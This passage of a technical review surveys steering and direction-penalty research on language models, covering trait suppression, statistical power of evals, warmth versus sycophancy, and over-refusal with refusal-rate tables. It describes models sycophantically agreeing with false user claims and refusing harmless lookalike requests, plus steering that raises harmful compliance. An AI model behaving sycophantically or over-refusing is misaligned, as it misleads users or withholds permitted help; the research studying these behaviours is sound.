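They then compared five places to steer: two points in the residual stream, the whole attention output, the three heads alone, and the three heads together with others that push the opposite way. They tried at least 11 strengths at each place and scored each method by the average trait control it could achieve while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Across six personas, each amplified and suppressed, steering the three heads alone came first in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

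Suppression matters more here, and steering the three heads worked best for it. This method ranked first for every persona in both models on a second version of the summary score, built from the lower edge of each trade-off curve. For sycophancy, it scored 90.1 in Qwen and 90.6 in Llama, while steering the residual stream at the usual point scored 73.2 and 42.2. It also preserved MMLU and IFEval scores best during suppression. For amplifying harmful traits, however, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered those scores less.

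The remedy may be harder to apply to larger models, because the relevant heads in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were spread over several layers. The collapse may not be universal, since steering attention outputs in Gemma did not reduce coherence even when the trait was at its strongest.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that training could also target specialised components, but they did not test this. They did not test for warmth or any other desirable trait either, so a coherent but curt answer would have counted as a success.

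### Making a fair comparison

Researchers should run each method at several strengths and compare the wanted behaviour at equal suppression of the unwanted trait. Otherwise, a method can appear less damaging only because they applied it weakly. Suppose a direction penalty lowers a sycophancy score from 60 to 20 and a warmth score from 70 to 55, while preventative steering lowers sycophancy to 40 and warmth to 65. Preventative steering preserves more warmth here, but it also suppresses less sycophancy. If a weaker penalty would also bring sycophancy to 40 but leave warmth at 67, the penalty is the better choice at that level.

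Testing several steering strengths also gives a steadier estimate of each side effect. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fit a straight line relating the judged score to the steering strength, and use its slope as the measure of the effect. They first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour without degrading the text, since behaviour is hard to judge from broken text. They also choose prompts that give the affected behaviour a chance to appear, because lost warmth, for example, would be hard to detect in answers to arithmetic problems.

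The comparison also needs a control with a random direction, which the audit by Zeng and colleagues lacked. For steering, a random vector of the same length is enough. Penalising a random direction with the same λ would be too weak a control, because in a space of 5,120 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a given activation is typically about 0.014, which leaves almost nothing to penalise. The control should instead shift the reading by the same amount as the original penalty. In the earlier worked example, the penalty lowered the reading on *v* by 1.6, so a fair control would train the model to shift its reading on a random direction by 1.6.

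The researcher should also repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, because a loss found in a single training run may be due to the seed. Asking one trained model the same questions again does not capture the variation between seeds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than chance would predict on one benchmark, and less often on another.

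Finally, the researcher should test the model before and after training on the same prompts, with the same judge and settings. Kaplan points out that the judge's biases then largely cancel out, unless the change affects only qualities the judge does not register. A judge that does not register warmth, for example, will not detect its loss however often the researcher repeats the test. Kaplan also compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise.

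### How small a loss a test can detect

Even a fair comparison can miss a small loss if the test has too few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its designers might have asked. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* prompts, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For a model that passes 80% of IFEval's 541 prompts, this gives

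1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/541) ≈ 0.034

or about ±3.4 points. For the difference between two independent runs with similar scores, the two errors combine and the interval widens by a factor of √2, to about ±4.8 points. If one model scores 80% and the other 77%, this calculation cannot rule out chance.

It also assumes that the two models answered separate samples of prompts. If both answered the same 541, mostly the same prompts will have been hard for both, and subtracting the scores prompt by prompt cancels out that shared difficulty. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that the paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. That brings the interval back to about ±3.4 points. It may be narrower still, because a fine-tuned model usually resembles its original more closely than two unrelated models resemble each other.

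Suppose the original passes 433 prompts. After training with a penalty, the model fails 27 of those but passes 16 that the original failed. The net loss is 11 prompts, or 2.0 points. Only the 43 prompts whose result changed contribute to the variance, which is about 43/541 − (11/541)² = 0.079. The interval is

1.96 × √(0.079/541) ≈ 0.024

or ±2.4 points. The estimated change therefore lies between a loss of 4.4 points and a gain of 0.3. A paper could correctly report "no significant loss" here, but the data are compatible with a loss more than twice as large as the one observed.

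By Miller's power calculation, a test of this size will detect a loss 80% of the time only if the loss is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.4 points in this example. If the true loss were 2 points, the result would be significant only about 38% of the time. Detecting a 1-point loss 80% of the time would take about 6,200 prompts, more than eleven times as many as IFEval has.

Averaging several answers to each question can make smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference between typical models is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many answers averaged per question. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random instead, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

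Closely related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that treating them as independent made standard errors up to three times too small. The 200 answers per trait in *Steering at the Source* come from only 20 questions, so they are not 200 independent observations. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of most questions and treats each set of six as one unit.

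Running many tests creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant change even if nothing has changed. When *evalci* (2026) corrected for multiple comparisons in a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Before claiming that a penalty is safe, a developer should decide how large a loss would matter, and make the claim only if every loss in the interval is smaller than that. If the limit is 3 points, the IFEval example doesn't support the claim, because its interval extends to a loss of 4.4 points.

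## Warmth and sycophancy

Training a language model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic, although the two traits are easy to tell apart in a single exchange. Suppose a user says she has had a miserable week and thinks 18 − 12 is 5. "I'm sorry it's been such a bad week" is warmth, "You're brilliant" is praise, and "Yes, it's 5" is sycophantic agreement. The best reply is sympathetic and gives the right answer, 6. If she had written 6, "Yes" would be genuine agreement. A developer who penalises sycophancy wants the model to stay sympathetic and to keep agreeing with users when they are right.

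### Making models warmer

The clearest evidence that warmth and sycophancy change together comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the model's answers warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. To check that the training had increased warmth, they measured how much more probable each model's answers were after a phrase like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

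The researchers compared the original and warm models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all these task averages and presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

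The warm models did worse than the original models by 7.4 points, and by 11.9 points when the question included a sentence expressing sadness. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness to the model made no significant difference, and expressions of admiration or deference narrowed the gap to 5.2 points.

In another condition, the user proposed a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. But the gap was already 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. So only about four of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the rest are errors the warm models make even when the user doesn't propose a wrong answer.

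The researchers ran four controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible.

| Control | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and refusal of harmful requests | Warm models matched the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU | A general loss of capability or safety, at least in the four larger models |
| Statistical adjustment for the length of answers | The gap shrank only from 7.4 to 7.0 points | Shorter answers as the main cause |
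| Fine-tuning three models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style | Error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below | Damage from the conversations or from fine-tuning as such |
| A system prompt that asked for warmth, with no fine-tuning | Similar losses, but smaller and less consistent | An effect that occurs only with fine-tuning |

The cold models are the most useful comparison, though an imperfect one. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth, and GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold training. The results also matter to developers considering giving up some warmth. Warm training consistently reduced accuracy, but cold training left it about the same in Qwen-32B and GPT-4o and improved it slightly in Llama-70B.

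None of these experiments involved a direction, so they do not show whether the models represent warmth and sycophancy together. Models could learn the link from text, in which people often soften hard truths to be kind, or from human raters, who may reward a warm answer over a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but they did not test this. They also mention that OpenAI reversed a change to ChatGPT's personality because of sycophancy, which shows the problem in a deployed product but is not evidence about directions.

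### Making models less sycophantic

Developers face the opposite problem, that reducing sycophancy may also reduce warranted support, and a test built around system prompts comes closer to measuring it. *FIGS* (2026) evaluates eight assistants on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 that call for "calibrated validation", in which the right response is to support the user. Sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok, the least sycophantic assistant, also had the highest failure rate on validation, withholding warranted support in 26.4% of those scenarios.

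A system prompt that asked for factual answers reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also caused new failures of validation, about half of them severe. In a smaller test on 200 scenarios, two other prompts also increased validation failures. A three-sentence request for accuracy did so in three of four assistants, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth did so in two. These failures are a collateral loss, although they came from instructions rather than from changes to the models' activations.

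*FIGS* also gives a reason to test long conversations. In the evaluation, 94% of the cited sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a developer who tests only first replies could miss most of the sycophancy and perhaps most of the lost warmth.

### Directions for positive emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the link inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found directions for emotion concepts such as happiness, calm, fear and desperation. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post that summarises the result, the directions for "happy", "loving" and "calm" were associated with sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The curt reply to the user who was panicking about her presentation would fit this pattern.

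The post then repeats the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers generated 600 short stories for each emotion and averaged the model's activations over them. To reduce the influence of subject matter, they removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral stories on the same topics. They combined the directions for happy, loving and proud into one positive-emotion direction and added it at layer 40 while the model generated text. The strength α is relative to the typical activation length at that layer, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half that length. Qwen still worked at values from −0.5 to 0.5. The main Gemma experiment used values from −0.2 to 0.2, where the model's output was stable.

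The models answered 100 prompts in which users presented delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and similar claims. A judge model labelled the stance of each answer (sycophantic, appropriate or a refusal) separately from its tone (warm, neutral or harsh), because a single score for pleasantness could not distinguish a kind correction from flattery.

Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's answers and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Adding the positive-emotion direction made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting it had less consistent effects. At strongly negative values, Qwen's sycophancy fell sharply and its harshness rose, much as in Claude. Gemma did not become harsh at any strength, but the researchers steered it less than half as strongly, so the two models may differ less than this suggests. Subtraction largely made the answers sound distressed, and they eventually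 became incoherent. Some of the fall in sycophancy may therefore come from incoherent answers, a problem that Izawa and colleagues also found with low trait scores.

The researchers expected approval-seeking to be responsible for the sycophancy. They built a "compliance" direction from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Its cosine similarity with the positive-emotion direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, and adding it raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. They then removed the positive-emotion component from the compliance direction and steered with the remainder. Sycophancy in Qwen fell to about 18%, and the answers stayed warm in tone. When they instead removed the compliance component from the positive-emotion direction, the remainder still increased sycophancy.

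*The Geometry of Yes* presents the compliance remainder as a possible way to reduce sycophancy without losing warmth. The evidence for this in Qwen is weak because, with 100 prompts, a sycophancy rate of 20% has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, so a fall to 18% could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the direction no longer raised sycophancy to 80% once the researchers removed what it shared with positive emotion. Of the three possible causes of overlap, this points to a shared representation. That is a problem for developers who plan to protect warmth by orthogonalising, because the part they remove may be the part that drives sycophancy.

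The directions come from synthetic stories about emotions. Steering with them shows that they can cause sycophancy, but not that a model uses them when it flatters a user in an ordinary conversation.

### Agreement with users who are right

A model can lose genuine agreement as well as warmth. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests each topic in two conversations, with the user taking opposite sides. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is deferring to the user, while one that agrees that the Earth is round and denies that it is flat is just correct.

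Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, prompting it to answer as a friend having a casual chat and to begin with yes or no. To build the steering direction, Buchan took the average layer 8 activation before answers that disagreed and subtracted the average before answers that agreed. Adding α times this direction should therefore make the model disagree more.

On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell from 93% to 33% at α = 1 and to 9% at α = 2. This would count as a success on a conventional sycophancy test. But agreement with well-established facts also fell, from about 96% to 78% at α = 1 and 72% at α = 2. Other measurements at α = 2 give smaller losses of 14% and 20%. For instance, the model became less likely to confirm that astronauts landed on the Moon or that vaccines do not cause autism. It had almost never agreed with the false versions of these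 claims, so testing only those would have shown no change.

The loss looks worse under an ordinary prompt. When Buchan removed the request to act as a friend, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on which it had been sycophantic, so there was almost nothing to correct. Steering with the same direction at α = 1 still reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Under the casual prompt, the corresponding fall in this experiment was 3%. The size of the contrast is uncertain, because the 3% is hard to reconcile with the 78% measured at the same strength in the dose test. Even so, a developer who tuned the steering strength on casual prompts could damage the model's answers to plain questions.

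The choice of contrast probably explains much of this. The steering direction was extracted by comparing all agreement with all disagreement, so it would capture a general tendency to say no. At layer 8, the subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement differed more than those for random splits of the same activations. But the steering direction projected almost equally onto both, so it did not capture this distinction.

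Buchan offers two explanations for why the sycophantic answers changed so much more than the factual ones. The distinction may lie in a few attention heads whose signals become diluted in the residual stream. If so, steering those heads, as Izawa and colleagues did, could spare factual agreement. Alternatively, the two kinds of answer may respond differently as the model generates text token by token, in which case steering heads at a single layer would not help. The experiment covers one compressed 8-billion-parameter model. An attempt on Mistral-7B was largely uninformative because steering reduced its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

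### Splitting sycophancy into parts

If these behaviours have separate directions, a developer could penalise one and leave the others alone. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that they do. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, and varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the answer contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as sycophancy. They then extracted a separate direction for each of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

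In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical between layers 2 and 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine then fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose again from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout. The geometry was similar in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The layer at which a developer applies a penalty could therefore matter a lot. In the simple model of a direction penalty, the wanted reading falls by the fall in the unwanted reading multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. An early-layer penalty on sycophantic agreement would reduce genuine agreement by 99% as much as it reduces sycophantic agreement, and a penalty at layer 25 would reduce it by about 7% as much. This difference between layers may also help explain Buchan's result, since layer 8 is fairly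 early. However, Buchan found the same loss of specificity at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the model along each direction. Adding the sycophantic direction made it agree with false claims and hardly affected its agreement with true ones. Subtracting the genuine direction stopped it agreeing with true claims and hardly affected its answers to false ones. These results don't establish that the two directions are separate, because a single direction for agreement in general could have produced the same pattern. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so pushing it towards agreement could not raise its agreement with true claims, and pushing it away had little room to lower its agreement with false ones.

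The geometry and two further checks give stronger support for the separation between these behaviours. The effects persisted when the researchers removed each direction's overlap with the others, and they report that the separation also holds in harder tests, including natural conversations over several turns. The result for praise is more convincing than the one for agreement, because steering towards praise barely changed either kind of agreement, even though genuine agreement had plenty of room to fall.

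The study did not include warmth among its three behaviours or distinguish deserved praise from flattery. A penalty on its praise direction could stop a model from telling a student that her essay is good when it is. An older study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, found one sparse autoencoder latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for empathetic remarks such as "I have braces, too", and another for extravagant compliments. Separate latents make it possible to target one of them, but they do not show that the model can lose one behaviour without the other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also lists the empathy latent among those related to sycophancy.

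Sycophantic agreement may divide further. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) separate factual sycophancy, in which a model first corrects a false claim and then gives in, from opinion sycophancy, in which it abandons a neutral position to adopt the user's view. For each type, they trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the model's activations, then tested it on the other type. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

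In Gemma-3-12B, the factual probe scored 0.98 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.91 and 0.61. The cosine similarity between the steering directions for the two types was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Penalising factual sycophancy might therefore leave opinion sycophancy largely intact in Llama, but would probably reduce both in Gemma. Developers cannot assume that traits separable in one model will be separable in another.

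Treating the two types of sycophancy separately also improved steering in Llama. A single combined direction could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many answers became neither sycophantic nor clearly non-sycophantic. With a separate strength for each type, Baez and colleagues reached 9% and 7%. They tested only inference-time steering and did not score warmth, so it is unclear whether the gain in precision extends to tone.

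### Borrowing scepticism from other roles

A developer might avoid using the sycophancy direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered with directions for three roles from Lu and colleagues' library: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. Each direction is the difference between the model's activations in that role and in its default manner, so it was built without examples of sycophancy. They compared these with a targeted direction built from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer.

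In the test, the model was given a user's opinion on a philosophical question and had to choose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. The main measure was the log-odds of the matching answer, and the second was how often the model chose it. The table shows how much each measure changed after steering. The researchers chose the steering strengths using a separate set of questions.

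| Direction | Gemma 2 27B: log-odds | Gemma 2 27B: rate | Qwen 3 32B: log-odds | Qwen 3 32B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, same strength as the roles | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

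Averaged over the three roles, the change in log-odds was 68% of the targeted direction's in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The order reverses for the rate of sycophantic choices, where the roles' effect was about 103% of the targeted direction's in Gemma and 62% in Qwen, largely because Judge changed Qwen's probabilities substantially without changing many of its choices. Random directions also reduced the log-odds in Qwen, by 0.76 on average with wide variation, so part of the effect of both the roles and the targeted direction in Qwen may come from disturbing the model at all.

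Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether scepticism made the model reject true claims. They gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Under both Skeptic and Judge, its answers contained the correct fact in all 16 cases. The unsteered model and the targeted direction did equally well, so the roles showed no advantage. Devil's Advocate got 13 right and left three unresolved. The check is much less sensitive than Buchan's because it has only eight true claims. A model that lost 20% of its agreement with true claims would still pass all eight about 17% of the time, if its errors were independent. In addition, a single AI reviewer graded the answers knowing which direction had produced each one, and most of the saved answers were cut off at 500 characters.

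The role directions were nearly at right angles to the targeted one, with absolute cosines below 0.17, but steering along them could still affect warmth. When asked about water, the model steered towards Skeptic gave an answer that opened with "I must respectfully disagree", while the unsteered model's answer was a simple clarification that water is a compound. One example cannot show a general change of tone, and the study did not measure warmth. Developers also cannot choose a role by its name alone, because steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it in Qwen.

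### The missing training experiment

Almost all the evidence about directions comes from steering finished models. A limited search found no study that penalises a sycophancy direction during training and then scores warmth. In the closest work, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used linear penalties to reduce sycophantic output, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues, who point out that such work measures sycophancy in only one way. Researchers have tested preventative steering with a sycophancy direction more directly, but mainly for its effects on safety, including changes in refusal.

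The outcome of such an experiment could depend on how researchers build the direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) links its method's performance to the quality of the direction and compares three versions for sycophancy. One was built from pairs in which the model either apologised and gave in or said it was confident and disagreed. This version had the largest effect on how often the model gave in, and it preserved coherence best. But the pairs differ in politeness as well as sycophancy, and coherence scores do not measure warmth. Penalising this direction might make a model less willing to apologise even when it had made a mistake.

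A better-matched contrast could use two answers that both express sympathy for the user's bad week, one accepting that 18 − 12 is 5 and the other giving 6. The researcher would also need pairs in which the user is right, so that the direction did not simply represent disagreement. After training, the researcher should test the model on false claims, true claims and users who need support, and score stance and tone separately.

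The support test would need to be larger than the one in *FIGS*. With 110 scenarios and a failure rate near 26%, the 95% interval is about ±8 points. If a penalty made the model withhold support from five more users in every hundred, a test of that size would probably miss it.

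## Caution and over-refusal

Caution, like agreeableness, is only partly a fault. Suppose one user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, so that he can store them apart, and another asks which ones to mix to make a flatmate ill. The model should answer the first and refuse the second. But the requests are worded similarly, so if a developer strengthens the model's caution, it may refuse both. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. If the developer then penalises over-caution, the model may start answering both.

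Most of the evidence on this trade-off again comes from inference-time steering, so it bears only indirectly on training.

### Why one adjustment changes both error rates

Imagine that a model refuses a request whenever its projection on a refusal direction exceeds 1. Projections for harmful requests average 2 and those for harmless lookalikes average 0, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Steering adds the same amount to every projection, with these results:

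| Amount added | Harmful requests refused | Lookalikes refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| +1 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| +2 | 99.9% | 84% | 16 points |

No row is better than another in both columns, because steering shifts both groups equally and leaves their overlap unchanged. To reduce both errors, an intervention would have to move the groups further apart.

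A direction penalty involves the same trade-off as steering. By the formula derived earlier, it divides every projection by 1 + λ, so the projections of harmful requests, which are the highest, fall the most. At λ = 1, the model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of lookalikes, the same rates as when steering subtracts 1. As with warmth, these refusals are most likely to be lost if the fine-tuning data contain no requests that call for them, for instance because the developer trains only on ordinary, harmless tasks.

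### Eleven directions, one trade-off

This threshold model assumes a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions, and whether some of those directions avoid the trade-off. They built 11 directions, each by contrasting 32 prompts that call for one kind of refusal with 32 harmless prompts. The refusal prompts included requests for hate speech, requests for help with crimes, requests that treat the model as a person and requests too incomplete to answer.

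The directions differ by more than sampling noise can explain. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions built from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines above 0.95.

The researchers then steered Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B along each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows the range across the 11 directions in Gemma.

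| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

Correct refusals and over-refusals both rise with strength, whichever direction is used, but over-refusals make up more of the increase at higher strengths. Averaged over the directions, going from strength 10 to 30 adds 2 percentage points of correct refusal and 32 of over-refusal. In Llama, correct refusals rose more than over-refusals at low strength. Along the direction for help with crimes, a strength of 1 raised correct refusals from 44% to 60% and over-refusals from 26% to 31%, but by 2.5 the model refused everything.

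The directions are easiest to tell apart at moderate strength. Those built from safety-related prompts saturate at lower strengths, while those built from incomplete or unsupported requests take effect more gradually. This difference can make one direction look more precise than another. At strength 30, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led Gemma to refuse 38% of harmless prompts, compared with 65% for a direction built from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless lookalikes. Both had a correct refusal rate of about 95%. At strength 10, both had about 24% over-refusal and 95 to 96% correct refusal, so a developer would do better to lower the strength than to switch directions.

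These figures are less reliable as measures of change from the unsteered model. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that each unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Yet at zero strength Llama refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, and Gemma's over-refusal rate is already far below half at strength 10. The comparison between strengths does not depend on this baseline.

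The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal, so the user with the cleaning products would get no answer either way. Gemma cited its limits as a program in every refusal when the researchers steered it along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, and cited safety or ethics in every refusal when they steered it along the direction for inappropriate topics.

The directions may behave so similarly because different kinds of refusal activate many of the same sparse autoencoder latents. For each kind, the researchers ranked Gemma's latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two kinds shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 latents at each of three layers. Steering with only the top ten latents for each kind produced the same trade-off. However, most of the 11 comparisons used the same pool of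 harmless prompts, which may have inflated the overlap.

The measurement of over-refusal is also uncertain. A classifier called WildGuard labelled which answers were refusals. It matched the human annotators on 96.3% of the XSTest answers they agreed on, but the annotators disagreed with one another on about 11% of answers. One disputed reply, which WildGuard labelled a refusal, asked what food the user's friend liked before recommending a restaurant. Some of the measured over-refusal may therefore be reasonable requests for more information.

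### Optimising one vector for both kinds of prompt

If no ready-made direction separates the two kinds of prompt, a developer can try to construct one. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with an ordinary refusal vector *r* and adjust it so that the model keeps the effect of *r* on harmful prompts and behaves on harmless prompts as if nobody had steered it. Let *z*(*v*, *x*) be the activation at the last token of prompt *x*, at a later layer, when the vector *v* is added at an earlier one. OPIUM minimises

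|*z*(*v*, harmful) − *z*(*r*, harmful)|² + λ|*z*(*v*, harmless) − *z*(0, harmless)|²

subject to |*v*| = |*r*|. The first term pulls the model towards the steered version on harmful prompts, the second pulls it towards the unsteered version on harmless ones, and λ sets the balance. After each step of the optimisation, the method rescales *v* to the length of *r*.

At the layer where steering acts, *v* shifts every prompt by the same amount, as in the threshold model. OPIUM compares activations at a later layer because the shift may affect the two kinds of prompt differently there.

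Aravindan and colleagues tested the vectors on 320 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 318 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A judge classified each answer to a harmless prompt as full compliance, safe partial compliance or refusal.

| Model | Intervention | Compliance with harmful prompts | Full compliance with harmless prompts | Full or partial compliance with harmless prompts |
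|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 32.50% | 56.29% | 95.28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% | 88.36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 27.50% | 61.32% | 94.34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.31% | 43.71% | 56.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector | 15.31% | 38.99% | 51.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 20.31% | 41.01% | 54.09% |

In Qwen, the ordinary refusal vector more than halved harmful compliance, but it also cut full compliance with harmless prompts by 18 points. Most of that drop came from answers that became partial, while outright refusals rose by only 7 points. OPIUM raised full compliance above its original level but lost most of the safety gain. It lowered harmful compliance by 5 points, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary refusal vector. With 320 prompts, the 95% margin of error is also about 5 points, so even this smaller gain is uncertain.

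A crude baseline for these results is to apply the ordinary refusal vector to a random share of prompts. In Llama, steering half of the prompts would give an expected harmful compliance of 20.31%, the same as OPIUM, and full compliance with harmless prompts of 41.35%, slightly better than OPIUM's 41.01%. The optimised vector therefore did no better in Llama than random use of the ordinary one. Fixing the vector's length does not prevent this, because the optimisation can still rotate the vector towards directions that have less effect.

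In Qwen, OPIUM does better by the same calculation. Steering 27% of prompts would match its harmful compliance, but the model would fully comply with only about 51% of harmless prompts, ten points less than with OPIUM. So in Qwen the optimisation seems to have found a vector that affects responses to harmful and harmless prompts differently.

Aravindan and colleagues also used the method on side effects of other traits. Steering Qwen towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised its harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. Removing the refusal direction from the corrigibility vector did not fully reverse this increase in Qwen, and in Llama it weakened the effect on corrigibility. This is further evidence that orthogonalisation at one layer gives weak protection against side effects. OPIUM brought harmful compliance back to about its original level or below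 while keeping the intended trait.

A developer using this method must repeat the optimisation for every new vector and has no principled way to choose the comparison layer. The method may also fail when the two behaviours are closely entangled. Aravindan and colleagues optimised only a steering vector, so their results do not carry over directly to fine-tuning. A developer could train the weights with the same two terms, matching a more cautious model on harmful prompts and the original on harmless ones.

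### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model wrongly refuses a request, it often still represents the request internally as harmless, which would make over-refusal easier to correct. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat formatting that follows it.

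At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, and harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. At the end of the markers, activations grouped by the model's decision, and those same requests lay closer to others it refused. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

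Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it cannot show that steering along the refusal direction left the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal and the direction might promote it regardless of that assessment.

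If the separation holds, a developer could penalise the refusal direction only on prompts whose harmfulness projection is low. The user storing cleaning products would get an answer, and the penalty would not apply to the request to poison a flatmate. How well this worked would depend on how accurately the activations identify harm in difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues measured that accuracy by checking whether each prompt's activations were closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones.

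| Model | Wrongly refused harmless prompts identified as harmless | Wrongly answered harmful prompts identified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

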